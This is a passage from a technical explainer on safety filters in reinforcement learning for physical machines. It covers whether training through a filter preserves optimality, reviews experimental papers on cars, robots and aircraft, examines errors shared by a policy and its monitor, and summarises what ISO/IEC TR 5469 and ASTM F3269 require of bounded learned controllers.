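### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about machines for which any failure is unacceptable, so a safe policy must avoid failure with probability 1. It has five premises:

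- The filter is valid. Whatever the policy proposes, the filter applies an action from the safe action set. If the machine's response is partly random, every possible next state must lie in the control invariant set.
- The filter is sufficiently permissive. It passes every safe action unchanged, where "safe" refers to the largest control invariant set that exists.
- Every training episode starts inside that set.
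- The machine, the reward function and the filter stay the same over time, and rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm converges on ordinary problems of this kind, and the conditions it needs, such as trying enough actions in enough states, still hold with the filter on.

Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it meets the first two conditions. For the cart, a filter that projects +1 to −2.86 m/s² and one that replaces it with −4 both qualify, because the theorem allows any safe action to replace an unsafe one. The barrier-function filter that preserves half of the cart's spare distance does not qualify, because it rejects −3, which is safe.

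### Why training then loses nothing in the limit

"Optimal" here means having the highest expected discounted reward among all policies that never fail. Let *V*(*s*) be the highest return achievable from state *s*. In the filtered environment, it satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over all proposals *a* of { *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] }

where φ(*s*, *a*) is the action the filter applies, *r* is the reward, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over the possible next states *s*′. For the best safe policy, the equation is

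*V*(*s*) = max over all safe actions *b* of { *r*(*s*, *b*) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] }

Because the filter is valid, it turns every proposal into a safe action, so the maximum over proposals can't exceed the maximum over safe actions. The filter is also permissive, which means the policy can take any safe action by proposing it, so the two maxima are equal. The two equations are therefore the same, and with bounded rewards and γ below 1 they have only one solution. So a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, as long as the filter stays on.

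Markgraf and colleagues had proved that the two placements of a projection have the same optimal value, but both include the filter. The theorem instead compares filtered training with the best that any safe policy could do.

This result doesn't cover how long training takes. It carries over convergence guarantees for methods such as Q-learning with a table of values, but training with neural networks usually has no such guarantee. A policy can still get stuck where the gradient vanishes, or reach the optimum while depending completely on the filter.

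Oh and colleagues cite Gros and colleagues among the sources of a "common misconception" that filtering limits performance. But the two results are compatible, because Gros and colleagues describe a loss that arises when training ignores the projection, which is an argument for filtering during training.

### A filter that is too cautious

Suppose the cart has to reach a stop just short of the wall in as little time as possible, and its filter is based on a braking deceleration of 2 m/s² when the real brakes can reach 4 m/s². The filter is valid but not permissive enough. At 8 m from the wall, the cart could stop from √(2 × 4 × 8) = 8 m/s, but the filter allows only √(2 × 2 × 8) = 5.7 m/s. If the controller can act continuously, the last 8 m take at least 2 s with the real brakes and 2.8 s under the filter.

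Training with the filter can't recover the 0.8 s, and neither can training without it if the same filter is on in operation, because the filter then enforces the same speed limit. The argument with the two equations still holds when "safe" is replaced by "permitted by this filter", so filtered training can reach the best return that this filter allows. The filter's strictness is therefore a reason to train without it only if engineers will later operate the machine with a less strict filter or none.

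Relaxing the filter during training, as Anderson and colleagues do, violates the assumption that the filter stays the same. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a filter that is cautious at first and changes as data about the environment accumulate. After the first update, at around 1,000 episodes, the reward dropped because the policy was in effect acting in a different environment, then recovered as the policy adapted.

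### Goal and Circle

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training on two simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a public benchmark. In Goal, a small car must reach a fixed position without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it must drive along a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall.

They could not compute a perfect filter for these tasks, which have 72 and 40 observed variables. Instead, they used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy that keeps the car safe, and a network that estimates how safe it can stay. They built two filters from these networks:

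- The value-based filter relies on the network's safety estimate to decide whether to accept an action.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action if the car comes almost to a standstill without a violation.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trained the policies behind each filter. One baseline was SAC without a filter, with each episode ending at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which allows some violations but keeps their expected number within a limit. Each method was run with five random seeds.

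Training with the rollout-based filter produced no violations in either task with any seed. Training with the value-based filter produced some, but fewer than either baseline. CPO had the most violations in Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most in Circle.

Neither filter lowered the final return below that of unfiltered SAC. In Circle, policies trained with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others and ended with a clearly higher return. In Goal, the speedup in learning was smaller and the final returns were similar. Oh and colleagues attribute this difference to the tasks. Fast driving in Circle often leads to the wall, so the filter prevents more wasted attempts there than in Goal, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway.

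The count of zero violations doesn't include the training of the fallback policy. That took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 for the Goal policies and 150,000 for the Circle policies, and the paper doesn't report how often the car hit something during that training.

The comparison with CPO is also weaker than it looks. Oh and colleagues write that all methods had networks of the same capacity, but their appendix lists 64 neurons per layer for CPO and 256 for the others. They also tuned the threshold of the value-based filter but used CPO as released. The comparison with unfiltered SAC is fairer, but they did not test the SAC policy with a filter added after training, so the experiment can't show whether the filter had to be present during training.

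### Adding the filter afterward

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a mathematical limit on what a finished policy can lose when engineers add a filter to it. The loss in return is at most

√2 · γ · *A*_max · √δ / (1 − γ)²

where *A*_max is the largest advantage of any action and δ measures how far the filter changes the policy's probabilities of choosing each action. With γ = 0.99, *A*_max = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so in this case the bound guarantees nothing. Whether the real loss is large has to come from experiments. In the quadrotor simulation, for instance, training with the filter raised the return by 6.9% over adding it afterward.

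#### A learned filter

*FAITH* (2026) trains a filter and a policy at the same time. One network estimates the worst harm that will follow an action, such as how far the machine will enter a forbidden area. A second network, the filter, learns to change the proposed action as little as possible while keeping that estimate at or below zero. PPO trains the policy on the movements the filtered actions produce, with no safety term in the reward.

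In the simplest test, a point on a line must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward is highest 2 units away. The second test is a car-and-circle task like the one above. *FAITH* reports averages over three seeds:

| Method | Return, line | Safe episodes, line (%) | Return, circle | Safe episodes, circle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, computed exactly | −219.37 | 100 | – | – |
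| PPO trained through an exact filter | −219.40 | 100 | – | – |
| PPO trained through the learned filter | −220.64 | 100 | 19.20 | 100 |
| Learned filter applied only in operation | −230.45 | 97.52 | 8.96 | 98.44 |
| PPO trained through a filter based on a simplified model | −241.39 | 99.95 | – | – |

The second row comes close to meeting the theorem's premises, and its return is only 0.03 below the best possible. With the learned filter, the return is 1.3 below the best possible if the policy trained through the filter and 11.1 below if it trained without it. On the circle, leaving the filter out of training cut the return by more than half, although results varied widely between seeds.

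The poor filter in the last row uses a model that leaves out the limit on acceleration. The policy's return ended 22 points below the best, and the policy still wasn't completely safe. With a less cautious setting of the same filter, every episode contained a violation.

Leaving the learned filter out of policy training also changes the filter, because it learns from data that the policy generates. *FAITH* suggests that a policy trained without the filter proposes more unsafe actions, which makes a good filter harder to learn. This may explain why safety was lower, but it also means that the two policies ran behind different filters. Adding the finished filter to an ordinary PPO policy would have been a cleaner test. A new policy that was trained through the finished filter did about as well as the original.

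The method does not protect the machine during training, because the harm estimate needs examples of unsafe states. The paper also gives no results for the trained policy with the filter off.

Results on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints are less favourable to filtered training. The robot had to walk without entering protected areas, such as where a person stands. A policy trained without any safety term stayed out of them in 80.37% of 4,096 episodes. *FAITH* raised this to 99.95% and kept 97% of the return. But a simple barrier-function filter added to the finished walking policy reached 99.71% with almost the same return, 2,362 against 2,365. At a stricter setting, the filter matched *FAITH*'s 99.95%, but its return fell to 2,182.

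When the robot also received a push at the start, *FAITH* was safe in 85.45% of episodes and the best added filter in 84.52%, but *FAITH* had a lower return, 80.0 compared with 115.5. Its policy had learned to let the robot fall away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. The two methods use different filters, so neither result isolates the effect of training.

#### Robots playing against each other

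*FAITH*'s comparison changed the filter along with the training. *Turning Safety into Competence* avoids this by training its filter first and adding the same finished filter to policies that had trained without it. Two simulated four-legged robots compete on a 5.2 by 3 m field, each trying to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out.

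The filter learned to keep its robot safe against an opponent that tries to make it fail. It looks for a safe action close to the proposed one and uses a fallback policy if it finds none. The competing methods had no filter in training and learned safety in four other ways. The researchers trained each method with five seeds and played all versions against each other. Arrows show the change when they added the filter to a finished policy:

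| Training | Games won, symmetric (%) | Safe games, symmetric (%) | Games won, asymmetric (%) | Safe games, asymmetric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
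| Automatically adjusted penalty | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |

In the symmetric game, the added filter made every policy safer but changed each one's share of wins by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the asymmetric game, three of the four policies won less often with the filter, and one policy's share of wins fell by 22 points. In both versions, the policies trained with the filter won far more games than any of the others.

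The paper's explanation is that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter often interrupts their play, whereas policies trained with it have learned tactics that avoid needless overrides. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often the filter intervened. The filter may also have helped by preventing falls early in training, so that the policies could practise tactics sooner. The researchers noticed that feints and sudden stops appeared earlier when policies trained with the filter.

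The paper extends the theorem to games. If both robots have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The learned filter is far from perfect, since 10 to 12% of games still contained a violation. Even so, in the symmetric tournament, the strongest opponent's win rate against the filtered policy exceeded its loss rate by only 11 percentage points, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods. An opponent trained to beat the filtered policy might do better.

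A real robot then played ten games in each role against a person. The policy trained with the filter succeeded in seven attacks and seven defences. The best competing policy succeeded in five attacks and six defences, a small difference for so few games. The competing policies ran without the filter on the real robot.

### When the filter stops the machine short of its goal

A filter added after training can also prevent a controller from completing its task. Suppose a robot's controller sets its velocity directly and steers toward a goal at (0, 0). A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0), and the robot approaches along the x-axis from the right. At (4, 0), on the obstacle's edge, the controller proposes a velocity of (−4, 0), straight into the obstacle. The filter replaces this with the nearest permitted velocity, which is zero, so the robot stops and never reaches the goal.

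The robot gets stuck only if it starts exactly on the line, because the resting point is unstable. At a small sideways distance *y* from the line, a controller that proposes minus the robot's position outputs about (−4, −*y*). The filter removes the part that points into the obstacle, and because the obstacle's edge is curved, the remaining velocity is about (0, 3*y*). The robot therefore slides away from the line, around the obstacle and on to the goal.

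A controller that corrects sideways errors five times as strongly outputs (−4, −5*y*), and the filter changes this to (0, −*y*). The robot now slides back toward the line, so the resting point is stable and the robot gets stuck there from a region of starting positions. Without the obstacle, both controllers would reach the goal from any starting position.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such resting points, and also cases in which a filter makes the machine circle forever or move ever further away. *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (2024) shows that choosing a different barrier function for the same set of safe states changes neither the resting points nor their stability.

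In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) instead optimise the controller with the filter in place. Their algorithm simulates the filtered robot from 512 random starting positions and measures its distance from the goal during and at the end of each run. It then adjusts the controller and two filter settings to reduce these distances. One setting determines how quickly the robot may approach a boundary, and the other determines how the filter measures distance when selecting the nearest permitted action. The algorithm also ensures that the controller would still reach the goal without the filter.

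The tests covered three two-dimensional problems, in which a robot had to stay inside a disc, pass one round obstacle, or pass five oval obstacles inside a rectangle. The initial controllers produced one, one and three stable resting points away from the goal, respectively. Optimisation removed all of these, and the robot then reached the goal from every starting position tested. Unstable resting points remained in both problems with obstacles. With a single round obstacle and a linear controller, at least one is unavoidable.

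According to one caption in the paper, some trajectories of the initial controller "converge to the unsafe set". In the text, though, they stop on the obstacle's boundary, which is still safe under the filter's definition, so these robots are stuck but haven't broken the limit.

Chen and colleagues changed the controller and the filter together and didn't test either change alone. The 2024 result rules out the permitted speed of approach as the cause of the improvement, so the remaining possible causes are the controller and the way the filter measures distance. All three examples use linear controllers with at most four adjustable numbers, so they don't show whether training a neural network through a filter removes stable resting points as reliably.

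## Wrong limits, changed limits and what safety standards require

The results on filtered training assume that the monitor's limits are either right or too cautious. But a limit can be too loose, for example because the brakes are weaker than the engineers believed. A policy trained with such a limit can learn the same error, so it may propose a dangerous action in exactly the states where the monitor would approve it.

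### When policy and monitor share a mistake

The cart's monitor assumes that the brakes can slow the cart at 4 m/s². If they can slow it at only 3 m/s², the cart needs 7.5²/(2 × 3) = 9.4 m to stop from 7.5 m/s. The wall is 8 m away, so a collision is certain. The monitor still calculates a stopping distance of 7.03 m and reports a permitted range of −4 to −2.86 m/s².

Even if the policy demands full braking from the start, the monitor takes a full second to find the problem:

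| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance really needed (m) | Range the monitor permits (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 8.00 | 9.38 | −4 to −2.86 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 4.63 | 6.00 | −4 to −3.80 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.38 | None |

The cart hits the wall about half a second later, at 2.9 m/s.

Every training method that uses the limit passes on its error. The corrected label is −2.86, a penalty deducts nothing for −2.86, and a filter in the simulator lets it through. If the simulator also assumes brakes of 4 m/s², a policy that has learned these limits well causes no violations in training or simulated tests, with the filter on or off, and the filter has nothing to correct. These results show only that the policy keeps to the monitor's limits, because neither the training nor the tests check whether those limits are safe.

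Suppose the monitor would approve a dangerous action in 1% of situations, and the policy proposes a dangerous action in 1%. If these errors are independent, both occur in 0.01% of situations. If the policy learned from the monitor which actions are dangerous, both could occur in up to 1% of situations, a hundred times as often.

The closer to the limit a policy learns to operate, the more of the limit's error it inherits. A driver who brakes gently, at 2 m/s², starts braking 14 m before the wall. The monitor doesn't change that driver's labels, and a policy that imitates them also stops in time with the weak brakes. A policy rewarded for speed has no such margin, because the fastest permitted approach follows the limit. Leaving the monitor out of training doesn't help if the simulator uses the same wrong braking value.

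The poor filter in the *FAITH* tests had a similar model error. An engineer can miss such an error by testing a controller with the same tool used to train it. The DIII-D policy, for example, was tested with the instability predictor used in its training.

### How often learned monitors are wrong

A learned monitor's errors are harder to find than those of a brake, which engineers can measure. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) measured such errors in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, using a simulated task in which a car had to overtake a slower vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. The car's ordinary controller ignored both vehicles, and the car collided or left the road in 46% of trials.

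Each filter had two networks. One was a fallback policy meant to keep the car safe. The other estimated the smallest margin to danger that the fallback policy could maintain from a given state. If this estimate was zero or below for the next state, the fallback policy took over.

The researchers corrected the estimates with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns measured errors into a safety margin. They

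1. simulated the fallback policy from 10,000 sampled states and recorded the margin it really achieved
2. calculated how far the network had overestimated each margin, counting underestimates as zero
3. found the value that 94% of these overestimates did not exceed
4. subtracted that value from every later estimate.

The real margin should then be no smaller than the corrected estimate in at least 94% of cases, averaged over possible calibration samples. This holds only if the car later meets the same kinds of states as in the sample. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the car may not, because the correction changes when the fallback policy takes over and therefore which states the car visits.

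They trained five filters that differed only in random seed and ran 50 trials with each:

| Filter | Value subtracted | Trials with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46 |
| Model 3 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Model 4 | 1.04 | 4 |
| Model 5 | 1.16 | 6 |
| Model 1 | 1.61 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 2.37 | 22 |
| All five, fallback chosen anew at every step | – | 4 |
| All five, fallback kept until the danger is over | – | 6 |

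Violation rates ranged from 2% to 22% when only the random seed differed. Filters with larger measured errors had larger values subtracted as a correction, but they still had higher violation rates.

The ensemble lets an action through if at least one of the five models approves it after correction. Otherwise, it uses the fallback policy of the model with the highest estimate. The paper's text describes the ensemble as matching the best single model, but the table gives violation rates of 4% for the ensemble and 2% for that model. The difference is one trial in 50, too small to rank them. An engineer using the ensemble doesn't have to know in advance which model is good. With only models 1 and 2, the ensemble had violations in 12% of trials, between the two models' individual rates.

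An ensemble gives less protection against a mistake that all its models share. All five models learned from the same simulator with the same settings, so an error in the simulated vehicles would probably carry over to all of them. A single overconfident model can also let a dangerous action through, because an action needs approval from only one model.

Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a test of the finished system. If *k* of *N* trials contain a violation, the probability that the next trial is safe is at least (*N* − *k*)/(*N* + 1), again as an average. Two violations in 50 trials give 94%, and reaching 99.9% requires 999 trials with no violations. The test covers the policy and filter together, so it can reveal a fault they share, but only if the trials include the real brakes. An engineer who retrains the policy has to repeat the test.

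#### One model for the limit and the control

In *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, Antonakis and Kraïem use the same learned model to set the limit and calculate the control commands. They trained a network on about six minutes of recorded flight to model how a simulated aerobatic aircraft moves. The limit encloses the states where the network's uncertainty is at most ten times its average on the training data. The controller predicts the aircraft's motion over the next 4 s and adjusts the pilot's commands to keep it inside the limit.

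In three aggressive test flights, the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, reached up to 50° without this protection and stayed below 15° with it. Designers also don't have to work out limits by hand, but if the model is wrong where its uncertainty is low, both the limit and the commands will be wrong. Low uncertainty means only that the model has enough data, so if engineers added many recordings of stalls, its uncertainty about stalls would fall and the limit could widen to include them.

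### What margins do and what they cost

A margin helps only if it covers the actual error. If the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 4 m/s², the monitor underestimates the stopping distance by *v*²/24, which is 0.67 m at 4 m/s, 2.3 m at 7.5 m/s and 9.4 m at 15 m/s. A fixed margin of 1 m would cover the error at low speed but be too small at high speed. It is better to apply the margin to the uncertain quantity, here the deceleration, by having the monitor assume the weakest braking that engineers consider possible.

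If the brakes turn out to be good, this caution slows the cart unnecessarily, as any overcautious filter would. Assuming 3 m/s² instead of 4 raises the cart's minimum time for the last 8 m from 2 s to 2.3 s. Training with a stricter value than the monitor uses, such as 2.5 m/s², would give the policy its own safety margin, but it would drive even more slowly.

The bound on model error in a predictive filter works the same way. Raising it shrinks the permitted region, so engineers may choose a bound that does not cover rare errors, as in the flights with the real quadrotor.

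In the overtaking trials, a larger margin did not steadily reduce violations. Tabbara and colleagues give two possible reasons. Fifty trials is a small sample, and a cautious filter hands over to the fallback policy earlier, in states that were rare in that policy's training. They attribute model 2's violation rate of 22% to the earlier handover. Model 2's errors may instead have caused both the violations and its large margin, because the method gives the largest margin to the model with the largest errors. Every trial in the table without a violation was a success, so caution did not stop the car from finishing in those trials.

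### Limits that change after training

A correct limit can become wrong. A site manager may lower the speed limit, which changes only the rule. A worn brake also changes the machine, so the same command leads to a different next state, and both the monitor and the simulator need the new braking value.

Suppose the cart is moving at 7.5 m/s, 10 m from the wall. The upper limit on its acceleration is −0.75 m/s² if the brakes can slow it at 4 m/s², and −2.46 m/s² if they can manage only 3 m/s². A policy trained on labels corrected for the old braking value of 4 m/s² may still output −0.75 m/s² after the brakes weaken. A filter updated to 3 m/s² would correct this output by 1.7 m/s² each time, while a filter still set to 4 m/s² would leave it unchanged.

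| Use of the limit | Accepts a new value without retraining? | What stays tuned to the old value |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in operation | Yes | The policy's proposals, so corrections may increase |
| Output layer that receives the range | Yes | The choice within the range, if the new ranges are unlike those in training |
| Network input only | Partly, because the output may leave the new range | The network's reaction to values it never saw |
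| Corrected labels | No | The labels and the network trained on them |
| Loss term, reward penalty or episode termination | No | The network's weights |
| Filter in the simulator | No | The policy and its estimates of future reward |

A network that receives the limit as an input, as in the cruise-control experiments, has the best chance of adapting to a new limit without retraining, provided the limit varied during training. A network without this input responds the same way under the old and new limits. If half its training records at 7.5 m/s predate a new speed limit and have the label 0, and the other half come after it and have the label −4, the network learns the average, −2, which is wrong under both limits.

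The machine also needs time to comply with a new limit. If the cart's speed limit drops from 8 to 5 m/s while it is moving at 7.5 m/s, no action can bring it within the new limit immediately. With brakes of 4 m/s², the cart covers 3.9 m before it slows to 5 m/s, or 5.2 m with worn brakes. The monitor therefore has to receive the new limit that far ahead, or permit a period of braking during which the cart is still too fast.

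The monitor can detect unreported brake wear by comparing the demanded deceleration with the measured one. In half a second of full braking, the worn brake slows the cart by 1.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s. The comparison is useful if it happens during routine stops, before the cart needs its full braking force.

#### What to log with each record

Engineers can reuse old records after a change only if they know which limits applied. Each record should therefore contain

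- the observed state and the time of measurement
- the limit in force, with the times at which the monitor calculated it and the filter applied it
- the version of the monitor and its parameters, such as the assumed braking
- the proposed action and the applied action, and whether the filter was on.

Keeping only the corrected action makes relabelling unreliable. If the driver's label was +1 and the record contains only −2.86, an engineer can't tell whether that value came from the driver or the monitor. If the record includes the original label and the state, a new monitor can recalculate the correction.

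Timing errors can produce unsafe labels even if every limit was right. After the cart has braked at −2.86 for half a second, the monitor permits only −4. If the log pairs this new state with the previous limit, the corrected label is still −2.86, which makes a collision certain from that state.

### What standards say about a bounded controller

A manufacturer that has trained a policy with the monitor's limits may want to cite that training as evidence when an authority assesses the machine. Standards recognise designs in which a conventional safety function bounds a learned controller, but they require the manufacturer to prove safety through that function.

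#### ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report on AI in and around protective systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adopts its text unchanged. The report's scope includes conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, as a safety filter does when a neural-network policy is the controller.

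The report assigns AI to usage levels according to its effect on the safety function. A policy under a conventional filter would probably belong to level C, which covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The report's example is AI that changes the "demand rate", or how often the safety system has to act. At level D, separation and behaviour control prevent the AI from having any such effect.

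Training with limits can greatly reduce the demand rate. In one 2D docking comparison, a plain policy needed 191 interventions per episode, while a policy trained with a violation penalty needed 0.6. If each intervention is a separate demand and the filter fails in one of every 100,000, it would fail about once every 520 episodes with the first policy and once every 170,000 with the second. But a wrong limit also lowers the number of interventions. The policy that proposes −2.86 with worn brakes never triggers the filter, although it needs protection on every approach.

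Under TR 5469, a training method gets no credit for lowering the demand rate. Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further, but only if risk stays acceptable when the AI fails. A manufacturer could therefore present the training as an additional benefit, but could not use it to justify a weaker filter. TR 5469 also ranks inherently safe design ahead of protective devices. Training a policy to stay within limits resembles inherently safe design, but TR 5469 contains no method for using AI in that design step.

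The chapter on control and mitigation lists several ways to make training more robust, such as adding simulated hardware errors, but training with a monitor's limits is not one of them. It favors a failure-tolerant architecture over improving the AI alone. It also warns that simple output limits can restrict a network so much that it only imitates the limiter.

If the monitor uses AI, the chapter requires developers to consider how independent it is of the controller when they justify the design. It sets no comparable condition for a conventional monitor, and it does not discuss a monitor whose limits were also used to train the policy. Where a safety argument relies on several networks, the chapter recommends showing that they have no common cause of failure. Its suggestions include using different teams, separate labelling rules and different training data. Five filters that differ only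 in random seed would follow none of these suggestions, and a policy trained on labels corrected by a learned monitor would not have labelling rules separate from the monitor's.

TR 5469 also recommends repeating the final on-site test of a stopping function often enough for statistical analysis, which would expose weak brakes on the cart. It calls for version control of data throughout a model's life, including records of where the data came from, but does not list the limit in force among the items to record. Its example classification permits learning during operation only at level D, so a level C policy could not keep training in service to adapt to a worn brake.

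#### Successor work and road vehicles

ISO and IEC have begun to develop TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* working draft, dated May 2024, describes requirements as well as guidance. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part again includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Its scope mentions neither training with limits nor the monitor's independence, but a scope is only an outline, so the specification may address both.

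For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) has a section on applying the ISO 26262 series, the main functional-safety standard for cars, to AI systems. Applying that series does not by itself settle whether limits used in training earn safety credit or how separate the monitor must be.

#### ASTM F3269 for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), known as F3269, describes an architecture for aircraft functions that have not gone through the usual certification process. A safety monitor checks the uncertified function, or its effect on the aircraft, and switches to a recovery function when necessary. ASTM allows this architecture to be used instead of conventional development evidence or alongside it.

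The standard's definitions make the certified components responsible for the bounds. Designers set the bounds in advance, as fixed or changing values, and any violation counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system, which includes the monitor. The definitions and the statement of purpose include no credit for training the uncertified function with those bounds. The 2017 edition came slightly closer, because one of its design principles was that repeated use of the recovery function in a single mission may indicate that the uncertified function is performing badly. The 2021 revision removed the list of design principles from its opening section.

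In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom helped write the revision, explain the thinking behind it. They report that a 2016 study of autopilots argued for "partial credit" for assurance work already done on the uncertified function. This idea comes from the 2016 study, not the standard, and they do not discuss whether training with limits would qualify for such credit.

Safety standards require the monitor to meet the same assurance level that the function it bounds would need without a monitor. If that function is critical enough for level A, the strictest, the monitor must meet level A too. Designers must also protect the monitor from unverified data. Every operating condition needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, designers must add it or forbid operation in that condition. Under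 this rule, a cart with worn brakes may not travel at 7.5 m/s when it is 8 m from the wall.

These rules restrict what flows into the monitor during operation. They do not address what flows from the monitor into the policy's training, so training the policy with the monitor's limits does not in itself break them. However, a manufacturer that does this can't present the policy's agreement with the monitor as an independent check.

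ASTM also wants manufacturers to be able to upgrade the uncertified function after certification with few changes to the approval. This makes it easier to retrain a policy when a limit changes. Changing the monitor's braking value doesn't have this advantage, because it alters a bound in the certified part. If the policy receives the limit as an input, a new monitor version also changes the policy's behaviour, so engineers have to retest the two together.
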